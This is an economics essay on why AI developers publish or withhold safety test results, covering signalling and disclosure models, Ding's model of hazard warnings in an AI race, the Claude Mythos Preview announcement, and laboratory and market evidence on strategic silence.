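A weak developer that publishes a flattering report takes a risk that a strong one does not. Let q be the chance that someone exposes the report as false or misleading, and let R be everything the developer would then lose, including any business the report had won. Imitating a strong developer is worth V − k − 2e − qR to a weak one, so a programme of only (V − k − qR)/2 is enough to deter it.

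With k = 0, q = 0.25 and R = 20, a programme of 2.5 is enough, and the strong developer nets 7.5. If R is 40, the expected penalty is 10, and weak developers gain nothing by imitating strong ones, even if the report costs nothing to produce. More generally, no testing programme is needed once qR + k is at least V. Then even a bare statement that a model is safe can be credible, though it should otherwise persuade nobody.

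Unlike a confidentiality cost, this penalty deters imitators without reducing the strong developer's payoff. But the strong developer is no less averse to publishing, so the intuitive criterion gives the same threshold for pooled silence as before. The result under undefeated equilibrium changes, because strong developers now lose little enough by separating that they prefer it to silence when k is low.

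The table compares three reputational costs in the Spence example with λ = 0.5.

| Reputational cost | Lowest k at which pooled silence survives the intuitive criterion | Lowest k at which pooled silence is undefeated | Largest programme weak developers would match at k = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Loss of 10 if readers are certain the developer is weak | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Bad press that costs any publisher 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
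| One-in-four chance that a weak publisher loses 40 | 5 | 5 | None |

The deterrent depends on penalizing false reports more heavily than poor records. If a weak developer's record were just as likely to come out when it stayed silent, and did the same damage, its expected loss would be the same either way and would not discourage imitation. The deterrent is also weaker for small companies. A start-up worth 15 cannot lose 40, so a one-in-four chance of exposure gives it an expected loss of at most 3.75, and it may risk a report that an established company would not.

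Strong developers can also suffer if outsiders mistake an honest error for deception. OpenAI corrected Astra's score on a medical test because the setup had been faulty, but critics could have called the error deliberate. If a strong developer that publishes has a one-in-ten chance of losing 40 this way, its expected loss is 4. Pooled silence then survives the intuitive criterion even when k is only 1. A large R therefore helps readers only if investigators seldom accuse the wrong company. The chance of exposure depends on who checks the results, and laws and outside tests can change who does.

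### A stigma that fades as others publish

A blackmail test is newsworthy when one company publishes it, but would probably be less so if every company published a similar test each month. The damage to a company's reputation from publishing such a test therefore depends on how many others do the same. This fits the reluctance to report first that Kolt and colleagues described.

Suppose that d is the share of developers that stay silent and that publishing costs 60d². A developer that published alone would lose 60, while one that published along with everyone else would lose nothing. In the example with verified scores from 0 to 100, the silent developers are those with scores below 100d, and readers value them at 50d. A developer right at the cutoff compares what it would gain in readers' estimation with what it would lose through stigma:

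gain from publishing = 100d − 50d = 50d

cost of publishing = 60d²

The two are equal at d = 5/6. If a smaller share of developers is silent, the developer at the cutoff does better by publishing, which lowers the stigma for the next. If a larger share is silent, it does better by withdrawing, which raises the stigma for those still publishing. Universal publication and universal silence are both stable, and 5/6 is the tipping point between them.

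Suppose developers respond each year to what happened the year before. If 80% of developers are silent at the start, that share falls to 78%, then 76%, then 73%, and eventually everyone publishes. If 90% are silent at the start, the share rises to 94%, then 99%, and then nobody publishes. A flat cost of 20, the average of 60d² over all values of d, would leave 40% of developers silent regardless of the starting share.

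Developers as a group do equally well in either stable outcome, since nobody bears any stigma and readers' estimates average 50 in both. Developers with high scores do better when everyone publishes than when nobody does, and those with low scores do worse.

Before the release of Opus 4, Anthropic manager Michael Gerstenhaber told Goldman that the company shared its safety standards to put pressure on other laboratories, in what Anthropic calls a "race to the top". In this model, a single company can start such a race only if its example brings the silent share below the tipping point. The silent share may also differ between kinds of results, so publishing a system card could be routine while publishing evidence of deception still made a developer stand out.

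### Conformity

A developer that worries about standing out may publish a report but make it look like everyone else's. Bernheim (1994), in *A Theory of Conformity*, studies people with different tastes who care about status, which depends on what others infer about those tastes. Many of them follow one rigid standard of behavior despite their differences if status matters enough, but nobody conforms if it matters little.

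Patel and Cartwright (2009), in *Social Norms and Naïve Beliefs*, work through a simple version. Each worker would privately like to work t hours a day, where t is anywhere from 0 to 20. Others think best of a worker whose preference is 10, because they regard someone below that as lazy and someone above it as neglecting other duties. If others believe that a worker's preference is b, working h hours gives a payoff of:

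−(h − t)² − E(10 − b)²

E is the weight that workers put on esteem. When E is 0.25, workers with different preferred hours work different hours, so others can infer their preferences. A worker who would like to work 5 hours works 6.5 to seem less lazy. When E is 1.25, there is an equilibrium in which everyone who would like to work more than about 2 hours works exactly 10.5. This norm need not match the preference that people most admire.

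Conformists stay at the norm because even a small departure can badly damage their reputations. Among workers whose preferences, b, lie between 2 and 20, the average value of (10 − b)² is 28. If observers thought that only someone with a preference of 20 would work slightly longer than the norm, doing so would raise a worker's figure from 28 to 100.

Readers of safety reports may likewise think best of a developer that seems neither careless nor alarmist. Critics called Google's card meager, while Altman accused Anthropic of exploiting fear. Developers with alarming results and those with reassuring ones might then both publish calm reports of the usual length. In Spence's model, a strong developer can leave such a pool by publishing more, unless the test has a ceiling. When reputation is at stake, the developer may not want to leave, because a longer report would make it look extreme.

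Patel and Cartwright also consider naive observers, who assume that people who work 11 hours like to work 11 hours. A small departure from the norm then does little harm to a person's reputation, so naive observers make conformity less likely and reduce the range of behavior that can become a norm. If readers took safety reports at face value, developers would have less reputational reason to make their reports look alike, but a weak developer could deceive those readers more easily.

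Instead of worrying about competitors, a developer may want to fit in with its readers. Khalmetski, Le Quement and Hoffmann (2026), in *Disliking to disagree*, model a sender who does not want the receiver to think that the two of them interpret evidence differently. As in Dye's model, the sender may or may not have a result. The sender discloses only results that leave little visible disagreement.

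Suppose a regulator is fairly confident that a model's danger is 60 on some scale, while the model's developer, who is less sure, puts it at 40. A new result moves the regulator's estimate halfway to the result and the developer's three-quarters of the way. A result of 80 brings both to 70. A result of 40 leaves the regulator at 50 and the developer at 40. The developer is therefore more willing to disclose the alarming result than the reassuring one.

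In this model, a sender tends to disclose results that support the prior opinion of whichever side is more confident. So a regulator with firm views would see a biased selection of evidence, even from a developer with no wish to appear safe. Khalmetski and colleagues find nearly the opposite pattern when the sender dislikes actual disagreement rather than the appearance of it.

### When good news looks bad

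Silence about a good result can also signal confidence. In *False Modesty*, Harbaugh and To (2018) consider a sender who can prove, at no cost, that it has met a standard. The receiver also has a little information from elsewhere, as diners do when friends recommend a restaurant. Readers of AI safety reports could likewise hear about a model from its users.

Suppose that developers' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and that a test shows only whether a developer scores at least 40. Readers hear either a favorable or an unfavorable account of each developer, and the chance of a favorable one equals the developer's score as a percentage. If nobody publishes test results, readers estimate a developer's score at 67 after a favorable account and 33 after an unfavorable one. A developer that scores 40 can therefore expect an average estimate of about 47, and one that scores 90 can expect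 about 63.

If readers assume that a developer that publishes a pass has only just passed, publishing is worth 40, so every developer that passed does better to stay silent. The assumption is reasonable, because a developer with a score of 40 would lose only 7 by publishing, while one with a score of 90 would lose 23. The D1 criterion rules out many pooling equilibria in Spence's model, but here it supports silence, because it implies that readers should attribute a published pass to the weakest developer that could have published one.

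The silence depends on that outside information. Without it, every developer that passed would have the same incentive to publish, so readers would have no reason to suspect that those publishing were the weakest. Readers would value a published pass at 70, the average score of the developers that passed, and silence at 50, so every developer with a pass would publish.

Another possible outcome is countersignaling, in which middling senders prove their quality and the best do not. If outside accounts identify the very best developers more reliably, there is an equilibrium in which those scoring from 40 to 87 publish a pass. Those above 87 stay silent and rely on their reputations to distinguish them from the developers that failed, which also stay silent. Feltovich, Harbaugh and To described a similar pattern in 2002 for costly signals, where the cost deters low types and high types do not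 need the signal.

Full disclosure is always an equilibrium too, so the outcome can depend on how developers behave at first. With the original outside accounts, suppose that developers scoring from 40 to 70 publish at first and those above 70 do not. In the next round only those below 64 publish, then those below 56, then those below 44, and finally none. If everyone from 40 to somewhat above 80 publishes at first, publication spreads instead until every developer with a pass publishes.

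Harder tests prevent this kind of silence. In the original example, if the pass mark is above 50, even a developer that readers suspect of barely passing is better off publishing. Low expectations have a similar effect, because if readers think most developers are weak, even a narrow pass is good news. Finer grades also prevent silence. With one mark at 40 and another at 60, all developers above 60 publish the higher grade. Readers can then infer that the rest scored at most 60, which makes the lower grade worth publishing too. A report that a model stayed below some danger threshold resembles an easy pass, so its developer could have more reason to publish an exact score than the bare result.

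Harbaugh and To found behavior consistent with their model among economists with doctorates. At universities with doctoral programs, 6 of 128 used a title such as "Dr." or "Professor" in their voicemail greeting, compared with 33 of 121 at other universities. On course syllabi, the figures were 1 of 124 and 29 of 70. More informal customs at research universities could also explain the difference, although the model allows for such customs, since the habit of using titles and the habit of omitting them can each sustain itself.

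False modesty is most plausible when a respected AI developer runs an easy test that readers already expect it to pass. Good news can also draw attention to bad news in a related area, as Lyon and Maxwell argued in 2004. For example, a developer that advertised its model's resistance to jailbreaks might invite questions about how well the model resists prompt injection.

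## What if rivals read the report too?

A published safety result that reassures investors or helps people defend against an attack may also show a rival that it is falling behind, and the rival may speed up its research in response. A developer deciding whether to publish therefore has to consider how both rivals and other readers will react.

### Investors and an opponent

Alfred Wagenhofer published the standard model of this problem in 1990. *Costly Disclosures in a Voluntary Disclosure Model with an Opponent* (Suijs, 1999) restates it and adds a fixed cost of publishing. In the model, a firm has verifiable proof of its value and decides whether to publish that proof. Investors value the firm at what they expect it to be worth. An opponent, such as a competitor, harms the firm if it believes the firm's value is above some threshold.

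Suppose that developers' scores on a test of technical progress are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and that publishing is free. A rival attacks any developer whose score it expects to be at least 70, perhaps by rushing out a competing product, and the attack lowers the developer's payoff by 50. In one equilibrium, developers scoring below 40 or between 70 and 90 stay silent, and the rest publish.

The silent developers have an average score of 40, so investors value them at 40 and the rival leaves them alone. If a developer with a score of 80 published, the rival would attack and leave it with 30, so it prefers to stay silent. A developer with a score of 95 publishes because it would still have 45 after the attack.

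Silence protects fairly good developers only because bad ones are silent too. If every developer scoring below 40 published, the rival would know that any silent developer scored at least 70. Because both groups stay silent, investors cannot tell a silent developer that scored 10 from one that scored 85. When a flat cost was the only obstacle to publishing, only the developers with the lowest scores stayed silent.

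Full disclosure is still possible. If readers take silence as a score of 0, every developer publishes, including those the rival will attack. In Wagenhofer's model, this is always an equilibrium. Universal silence is never one, because investors would value each silent developer at 50, and a developer with a score of 60 could publish without provoking the rival.

Suijs shows that when developers fear a rival, even a small fixed cost of publishing rules out full disclosure and can make universal silence possible. Suppose publishing costs 10, and the rival attacks if it expects a developer's score to be at least 60, which costs that developer 40. If everyone is silent, investors value each developer at 50 and the rival does nothing. A developer scoring just below 60 would net slightly less than 50 by publishing. One with a perfect score would net 100 − 10 − 40, which is also 50, so nobody gains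 by publishing. Without the rival, the same publishing cost silences only developers scoring below 20.

An easily provoked rival can lead even low-scoring developers to publish. Suppose the rival attacks when it expects a score of at least 20, the attack costs the developer 50, and publishing still costs 10. In one equilibrium, only developers scoring between 20 and 40 stay silent, and the rival attacks them all. A developer scoring 5 publishes to show that it is not worth attacking.

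### Ding's model of a safety warning

In Wagenhofer's model, investors and the opponent learn the same fact. Ding studies a warning that gives defenders one fact and lets a rival guess at another. In Ding's setup, a laboratory has tested its AI model and may have found verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. It can warn the public only if it has found such evidence, and even then it may stay silent. A warning proves that the hazard exists, and defenders respond, for example by patching vulnerable software.

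The laboratory also knows whether its research is advanced. The warning does not reveal this directly, but advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often, so a rival that sees a warning may suspect that the laboratory is ahead. The rival then either keeps to its planned schedule or speeds up its next research effort, such as a training run.

Five quantities determine what happens:

- b is what the laboratory gains by warning, from a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too and from any outside reward.
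- K_H is what an advanced laboratory loses if the rival speeds up.
- K_L is what a less advanced laboratory loses, which is smaller because it has less of a lead to protect.
- q is the probability that a laboratory with evidence of a hazard is advanced.
- u is how likely the rival must think it that the laboratory is advanced before speeding up pays.

A confirmed hazard raises u, because it makes rushing more dangerous for the rival. Each warning also has a preparation cost, such as the expense of outside validation. This cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to C, and only the laboratory knows it. Ding assumes that the rival would keep to its schedule if it had no news.

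Ding's Theorem 1 states that there is exactly one equilibrium outcome in which any laboratories warn. After silence, the rival keeps to its schedule. After a warning, it speeds up with probability x:

x = 0 if q ≤ u

x = b/b† if q > u, up to a maximum of 1

where b† = K_H + (1 − q)u(K_H − K_L)/(q − u)

A laboratory with evidence warns with probability (b − K_H x)/C if it is advanced and (b − K_L x)/C if it is less advanced. An equilibrium in which nobody warns also exists if and only if b ≤ K_L.

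Suppose q = 0.6, u = 0.4, K_H = 3, K_L = 1, b = 2 and C = 10. Then b† is 4.6, and the rival speeds up after 2/4.6, or about 43%, of warnings. Among laboratories with evidence, about 7% of the advanced ones and about 16% of the less advanced ones warn.

The rival responds to identical warnings in different ways because neither simpler response can last. If it never sped up, both kinds of laboratory would warn 20% of the time, and 60% of warnings would come from advanced laboratories. The rival benefits from speeding up when that share is above 40%, so it would start. If it always sped up, an advanced laboratory would lose 3 by warning and gain at most 2, so only less advanced laboratories would warn and the rival would have no reason to hurry. When it speeds up after 43% of warnings, 40% of warnings come from advanced laboratories, and the rival does equally well either way.

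### Why the most advanced laboratories warn least

An advanced laboratory that warns expects to lose 1.3 from the rival's response (43% of 3), while a less advanced one expects to lose 0.4. The advanced laboratory therefore warns only if the cost of preparing the warning is below about 0.7, and the less advanced one only if it is below about 1.6. If both had the same evidence and a preparation cost of 1, only the less advanced laboratory would warn.

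This reverses the usual result for verified scores, in which the best developers publish and the worst hide. It also makes each warning less likely to make the rival speed up. If officials published every laboratory's findings, 60% of the reports would come from advanced laboratories, and the rival would speed up after every report. Because warnings are voluntary, the rival can fully accept a warning's evidence about the hazard and still discount what it implies about progress.

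The pooling here is over progress, not safety. A careful laboratory and a careless one have the same reason to keep quiet if they are equally advanced, so the presence of a rival does not by itself help developers with weak safety results pass for those with strong ones. It could if the more advanced laboratories also had better safety records. The loss from revealing progress to rivals would then fall mainly on developers with strong safety results, which in Spence's model makes silence easier to sustain.

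Readers interested in safety also get fewer warnings when a rival reads the report. Without a rival, 20% of the laboratories with evidence of a hazard would warn of it, but with one, only about 10% do. If one laboratory in five has such evidence, about 18% of those that stay silent have it, so silence is little reassurance that a model is safe.

### When nobody warns

In the illustration, universal silence is impossible. Because b is greater than K_L, a less advanced laboratory with a low preparation cost would gain by warning even if the rival were certain to speed up.

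Suppose b is only 0.5. Every laboratory may now stay silent if its rival would take any warning as proof that the laboratory was advanced, and would speed up in response. A less advanced laboratory that gave a warning would then lose 1 and gain only 0.5.

D1 rules out this silence, but the intuitive criterion does not, because an advanced laboratory with a low preparation cost would gain by warning if the rival did nothing. An advanced laboratory with no preparation cost gains from warning only if the probability that the rival speeds up is below 17%, while a similar but less advanced laboratory gains at probabilities up to 50%. Under D1, the rival should therefore attribute an unexpected warning to a less advanced laboratory and keep to its schedule. Laboratories with low preparation costs would then warn instead of staying silent.

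However, this changes very little. In the equilibrium that D1 selects, among laboratories with evidence, about 2% of the advanced ones and 4% of the less advanced ones warn. An outsider watching a handful of companies for a year would struggle to distinguish this from complete silence.

### Paying laboratories to warn

Governments could reward warnings with money or protection from penalties. Suppose such a reward raises b from 2 to 4. Both kinds of laboratory then warn twice as often, at rates of 14% and 31%. But the rival now speeds up after 87% of warnings instead of 43%, so it speeds up four times as often overall.

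The share of warnings that come from advanced laboratories stays at 40%. A reward makes advanced laboratories more willing to warn, but the rival responds by speeding up more often, which discourages enough of those laboratories to keep the share constant. An official who checked only the number and technical content of the warnings would think the policy had worked and miss the faster race. If speeding up is harder for some rivals than for others, Ding finds that the advanced share rises a little, though less than it would if rivals' behavior did not change.

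Whether the reward makes an accident less likely depends on how much defenders achieve. In Ding's numerical example, a warning lowers the probability of an accident by 3 percentage points, and a rival that speeds up raises it by 4. On balance, each warning then lowers the risk by about 1.3 points if b = 2 but raises it by about 0.5 if b = 4. Total risk is lowest when b is about 1.7, and warnings increase the risk overall when b is above 3.45.

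Ding shows that voluntary warnings always lower the risk on balance if laboratories get no outside reward, such as publicity, for issuing them. A laboratory that warns only to prevent an accident that would hurt it too would not issue a warning that made the accident more likely. The result can fail if there is an outside reward, or if a warning protects the laboratory's own users while the rival's faster research endangers other people, whose losses the laboratory ignores.

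### Telling defenders in confidence

A confidential channel lets a laboratory inform defenders without informing its rival. Ding assumes the channel never leaks, but that a confidential warning is worth somewhat less to the laboratory than a public one, for instance because it reaches fewer defenders. Suppose a public warning is still worth 2 and a confidential one 1.7.

| | Public warnings only | With a confidential channel |
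|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that warn publicly | 7% | 8% |
| Advanced laboratories that warn in confidence | None | 9% |
| Less advanced laboratories that warn publicly | 16% | 19% |
| Public warnings after which the rival speeds up | 43% | 10% |
| Public warnings that come from advanced laboratories | 40% | 40% |

The percentages in the first three rows are shares of laboratories with evidence. Advanced laboratories can now report in confidence, so the rival can't speed up often without driving them all to do so. If the rival speeds up 10% of the time, the expected loss from going public (10% of 3) equals the 0.3 that an advanced laboratory gives up by reporting in confidence. Less advanced laboratories have less to fear from the rival and always go public.

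The channel gives defenders more information, but the public may see little of it. With these figures, there is also an equilibrium in which every warning is confidential. Customers then could not tell which laboratories had found a hazard, though officials could.

### Warnings that rivals do not believe

In Ding's analysis, the rival never doubts the hazard. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, examines what happens when a rival does. In the model, two laboratories each have a private system for detecting danger, and each decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to share its evidence. A laboratory that receives a warning may suspect that the sender is exaggerating to slow it down.

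In the model, laboratories may require too high a level of risk before they act, because they fear losing their place in the race, so even compelling evidence does not lead them to act together. Rivals may also trust a laboratory's evidence less if it discloses selectively to make a danger look worse. A warning is most credible to a rival that is nearly able to verify the danger itself. A laboratory with a long lead may be the first to find a hazard, but its warning is less credible because its rivals are poorly placed to confirm it.

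Ding's rival could also become more aggressive if it believes that the laboratory is advanced but doubts that the hazard is serious, because it then has less reason to hold back. If this lowered u from 0.4 to 0.2 in the original illustration, the rival would speed up after 59% of warnings, and the share of advanced laboratories that warn would fall from 7% to about 2%.

### Claude Mythos Preview

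Ding's main example is Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave access only to a group of technology firms and more than 40 other organizations, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own systems. It also offered up to $100 million in usage credits.

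Defenders did respond. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), by June the initial partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws, and the company was adding about 150 organizations to the project.

Sam Altman responded by calling the presentation "fear-based marketing". To Ding, the remark shows how a safety warning can also advertise a technical advance. If Altman was right that Anthropic gained from the publicity, that gain counts as an outside reward in the model, which then no longer guarantees that voluntary warnings lower the risk of an accident.

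A week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for vetted defenders that has fewer restrictions on security work. Willison's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) called it OpenAI's apparent "answer to Claude Mythos". The release may not have been a reaction, despite its timing, because OpenAI had started the access program in February. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) also reported on the day of Anthropic's announcement that OpenAI was already finalizing a similar model.

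Ding cautions that public records cannot establish whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. Researchers would have to compare OpenAI's actions with its existing plans. They would also have to distinguish faster work on capabilities from wider access for defenders, since wider access need not make an accident more likely. Ding's clearer example of a company reacting to a rival's progress is unrelated to safety. OpenAI reported that it began a concentrated effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere.

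### How well does the model fit?

The Mythos announcement supports Ding's assumption that dangerous findings and technical progress go together. According to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, the danger came from general improvements in the model, which had no special training in hacking.

Anthropic's evidence was also partly verifiable. The company described flaws that software maintainers had already fixed, and for others it published a cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint that lets a company prove later what it knew. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found that the model was more capable than earlier ones and significantly better at simulated attacks that require many steps.

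Outsiders confirmed only some of the claims about Mythos Preview. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting known flaws. Epoch was less sure that it was much better at finding new ones, because the partners had also begun to spend far more on looking for them. In curl, which is heavily audited, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Some sceptics had argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was just as good, but scores on several of the tests they relied on were close to the maximum, which hid the difference.

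The assumption that a warning contains no direct information about progress clearly fails here. Anthropic published benchmark results alongside the warning and described a "striking leap" in many scores, so rivals had little to infer. In the original illustration, an advanced laboratory that had to publish such figures would never warn, because its rival would certainly speed up and the laboratory would lose 3 and gain at most 2.

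Anthropic published anyway. It may have thought that helping defenders was worth more than its lead, or that its lead would be short in any case, since one of its managers told Axios that other companies would have similar models within 6 to 18 months. It may also have wanted customers and investors to see its progress. Ding's model leaves that motive out, but Wagenhofer's includes it. In the earlier example, a developer with a score of 95 publishes even though it knows the rival will attack.

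Anthropic also has more than one rival. If two rivals responded independently and the losses they caused added up, each would speed up after about 22% of warnings in the illustration, and laboratories would warn as often as before. But rivals watch each other, so if one speeds up, another may follow. A rival can also be a defender. Google was one of Anthropic's launch partners and builds competing models, so a channel meant for defenders can inform a competitor too.

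Finally, a rival that learns it is behind may not speed up. *The Effects of Disclosure Regulation of an Innovative Firm* models a firm that can reveal how much it has improved its production process. Disclosure discourages a competitor by showing that the firm is efficient, but encourages it by giving it something to copy. Ding notes that news of a laboratory's lead would discourage a rival if the lead were too large to overtake. Advanced laboratories would then have a reason to publish.

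Some evidence supports Ding's assumption that rivals try to catch up. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often. The danger may also restrain rivals less than Ding supposes. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race whose loser gets almost nothing, and finds that learning of a greater danger hardly weakens the incentive to deploy first.

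Keeping progress secret does not necessarily slow a race either. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. The firms find it harder to keep to a slower pace when capabilities are hidden, so a laboratory that stays silent to protect its lead may give its rival another reason to hurry.

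## Do people and firms pool as the models predict?

Silence has different causes in the models described so far, and each cause should produce its own pattern. A flat cost should silence only senders with poor results, while missing information or countersignaling should also silence some with good results. A taste for privacy should make people hide even when they would earn more by publishing. Researchers have looked for such patterns in laboratories, restaurants, health insurance, supermarkets and cinemas. They have also found signs that some readers don't realize silence is suspicious, a cause of silence that most of the models rule out.

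### Readers who take silence at face value

Return to the example in which developers' verified scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and let publishing cost nothing. A share n of readers are naive and value a silent developer at 50, the average for the whole industry. The rest know that only developers below some cutoff, T, stay silent, and value silence at T/2. A developer right at the cutoff does equally well either way when:

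T = 50n + (1 − n)T/2

Developers scoring below T = 100n/(1 + n) stay silent, where n is the share of readers who are naive. This cutoff is 33 if half of readers are naive and 9 if one in ten is. These developers stay silent because naive readers rate them more highly for publishing nothing than anyone would for their actual scores, so the result doesn't require that they dislike disclosure.

A flat cost of about 17 would produce the same cutoff of 33 without any naive readers, so telling the two causes apart requires knowing how readers value silent developers, not only who published. With the flat cost, readers value silent developers at 17, which is their true average. When half of readers are naive, the average valuation is 33, twice the true average. Together, the two causes raise the cutoff more than either does alone. With a flat cost of k = 10, the cutoff is 20 if no reader is naive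 and 47 if half are.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, looked for this overvaluation in a simple laboratory game. Senders could show private information to a receiver or withhold it, and the receiver then had to act. Senders showed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of withheld information, at least until they had received repeated feedback. Both sides also stated what they expected of each other. Senders' expectations were accurate on average, so those who withheld information were responding sensibly to lenient receivers.

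Film studios sometimes refuse to show a film to critics before its release, a practice known as cold opening. In *To Review or Not to Review?*, Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012) examined 1,303 widely released films and found that cold opening was associated with 10% to 30% more revenue at the American box office. Audiences also tended to be disappointed by these films. If filmgoers had treated the missing reviews as a bad sign, they would have expected less and had less reason for disappointment.

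An earlier version of *To Review or Not to Review?*, which covered 856 films, put the gain at 15% and found none in foreign markets or DVD sales. The lack of a gain there fits the explanation, because reviews and word of mouth have usually spread by the time a film reaches those markets. That version also estimated that filmgoers take one or two steps of strategic reasoning. Readers who stop after one or two steps of unraveling are suspicious of a developer's silence, but not enough to make the worst developers publish.

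Studios opened only 7% of those 856 films cold, which suggests that they thought filmgoers more suspicious than they were. So even when readers are naive, senders don't always withhold much, because they first have to notice that silence would help them. Brown and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation for the extra revenue, which is that studios may withhold the films that would have drawn a crowd whatever the critics wrote. In a follow-up paper, Brown, Camerer and Lovallo still interpret the extra revenue as a sign that filmgoers overestimate unreviewed films, which tend to be below average.

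### A health certificate in the laboratory

In these studies, the sender hides from a reader it can fool. Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2015), in *Privacy concerns, voluntary disclosure of information, and unraveling*, had a computer pay wages by a fixed rule, so nobody could gain from an employer's naivety. This makes their experiment a closer test of a confidentiality cost. They put 204 people into groups of six for 15 rounds. In every round each participant received a different productivity and chose whether to reveal it. Those who revealed it earned their productivity minus 100 points, and those who hid it earned the average productivity of everyone in the group who had hidden.

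The groups rotated among three markets. In the first, one worker had a productivity of 600 and the other five were between 200 and 300. In the second, five workers were between 448 and 607 and one was at 200. In the third, productivities rose in equal steps from 200 to 600. Because the cost of revealing productivity was substantial, the theory predicts that one worker will reveal it in the first market, five in the second and three in the third.

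Some groups played a neutral version, in which participants had a number and answered yes or no. Others read that the number was their state of health and that they could buy a health certificate. The payoffs were the same in both versions.

| Market | Share predicted to reveal | Share who revealed, neutral wording | Share who revealed, health wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| One productive worker | 17% | 18% | 19% |
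| Five productive workers | 83% | 62% | 53% |
| Evenly spread | 50% | 45% | 36% |

The theory correctly ranks the markets by how much people disclose, but where it predicts a lot of disclosure, people hid more often than predicted. Among those predicted to reveal, 20.8% hid under the neutral wording and 34.2% under the health wording. The payoffs were the same under both wordings, so the wording must have caused the increase. Benndorf's doctoral thesis, *Privacy and Economics*, which includes the experiment, attributes the increase to a taste for privacy.

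The wording had less effect on people with more to gain. In the market with five productive workers, a worker at 510 revealed 71% of the time under the neutral wording and 44% under the health wording. The best worker's rate fell only from 96% to 85%. A small increase in k would have a similar effect, since it matters most to senders who barely gain from publishing.

This is the most direct evidence that a dislike of disclosure can cause silence by itself, but it is hard to apply to companies. The computer randomly assigned participants a fictional state of health, so they had no real secret to protect. A company with actual secrets might react more strongly, but its shareholders would object if it gave up revenue merely because managers disliked scrutiny.

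Benndorf prefers limited reasoning as the explanation for why so many people hid under the neutral wording. The best worker in each market needs only one step of reasoning to see that revealing is more profitable. In the market with five productive workers, the one with a productivity of 448 needs five steps, because that worker has to foresee that everyone above will reveal. That worker revealed only about a third of the time, whichever wording the group had. A taste for privacy cannot explain the hiding under the neutral wording, and carelessness is not a good explanation either, since people who should have hidden revealed only 3.6% of the time.

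Hiding may even have been the right choice for that worker. If the others revealed independently at their average rates under the neutral wording, a worker at 448 would have earned about 365 by hiding and 348 by revealing. Some better workers failed to reveal, which raised the average for those who hid and made hiding profitable for someone who, in theory, should have revealed. A few people who unexpectedly hide can therefore give others a reason to hide, even when readers calculate the average perfectly.

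A concern for fairness may also have kept some people from revealing. In the market with one productive worker, everyone earned 300 if nobody revealed. If the best worker revealed, that worker earned 500 and everyone else earned 240. Competing companies are unlikely to spare one another, so this reason for staying silent probably doesn't apply to them.

Practice brought behavior closer to the theory. By the last rounds of the neutral version, more than 90% of choices matched the prediction. Telling participants what everyone else in their group had chosen made no difference. Benndorf also describes a 1989 experiment by Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey in which sellers could reveal the quality of their goods for free. Over several rounds, participants learned to play the equilibrium in which all the information becomes known.

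In a later experiment, Benndorf let participants act as employers who bid for workers. Cutting the cost of revealing productivity almost to zero dramatically increased disclosure, as the theory predicts. But employers bid less competitively for workers who had revealed their productivity, so less productive workers had less reason to reveal theirs. The models assume that readers pay a sender exactly what its proven quality is worth. If AI customers likewise paid less than full value for a proven safety record, publishing test results would become less attractive even with no confidentiality cost.

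### How much the dislike varies

Benndorf and Normann also measured how much people wanted to keep real information private, by offering to buy it on behalf of a large German company that would use it for marketing. About five in six participants sold, some giving up their contact details for as little as €5. The rest refused, some turning down as much as €50.

If confidentiality costs in AI vary as they did in the marketing experiment, k is small for most developers and prohibitive for a few. Such hidden variation, also present in the estimate from companies' earnings forecasts, would make it easier for weak developers to hide. However, the marketing experiment concerned people's own details, and differences in their distaste for advertising may be a poor guide to how much company policies differ.

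Other people may avoid getting a result at all. Schudy and Utikal (2017), in *Does imperfect data privacy stop people from collecting personal data?*, let participants decide whether to take a test before dealing with another player, as someone might take a medical test before buying insurance. Nearly everybody took the test when results stayed private unless the participant chose to share them, and also when there was a 50% chance that the result would leak. A substantial number declined it only when every result went automatically to the other player.

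This supports part of the missing-information explanation, since people who expect to lose control of a result may prefer not to have one. It also suggests that fear of leaks alone does little to discourage testing. AI developers have a further reason to test, because they need the results to improve their models.

### Salad dressing and health plans

Before the United States made nutrition labels compulsory, food companies could choose whether to print them. Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, used supermarket scanner data to study salad dressings before and after the change. Before labels became compulsory, every low-fat dressing had one, but most of the fattier dressings did not. Companies with good news had disclosed it, but unraveling was far from complete.

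Mathios found that the unlabeled dressings still differed widely in fat, and that the fattest lost a significant share of their sales once they had to carry labels. That drop doesn't prove that shoppers had been naive, because even shoppers who knew the average fat content of unlabeled dressings could not have picked out the fattest. If shoppers had judged the average correctly, the leaner unlabeled dressings should have gained customers when the labels appeared, whereas if they had underestimated it, most of the unlabeled dressings should have lost some.

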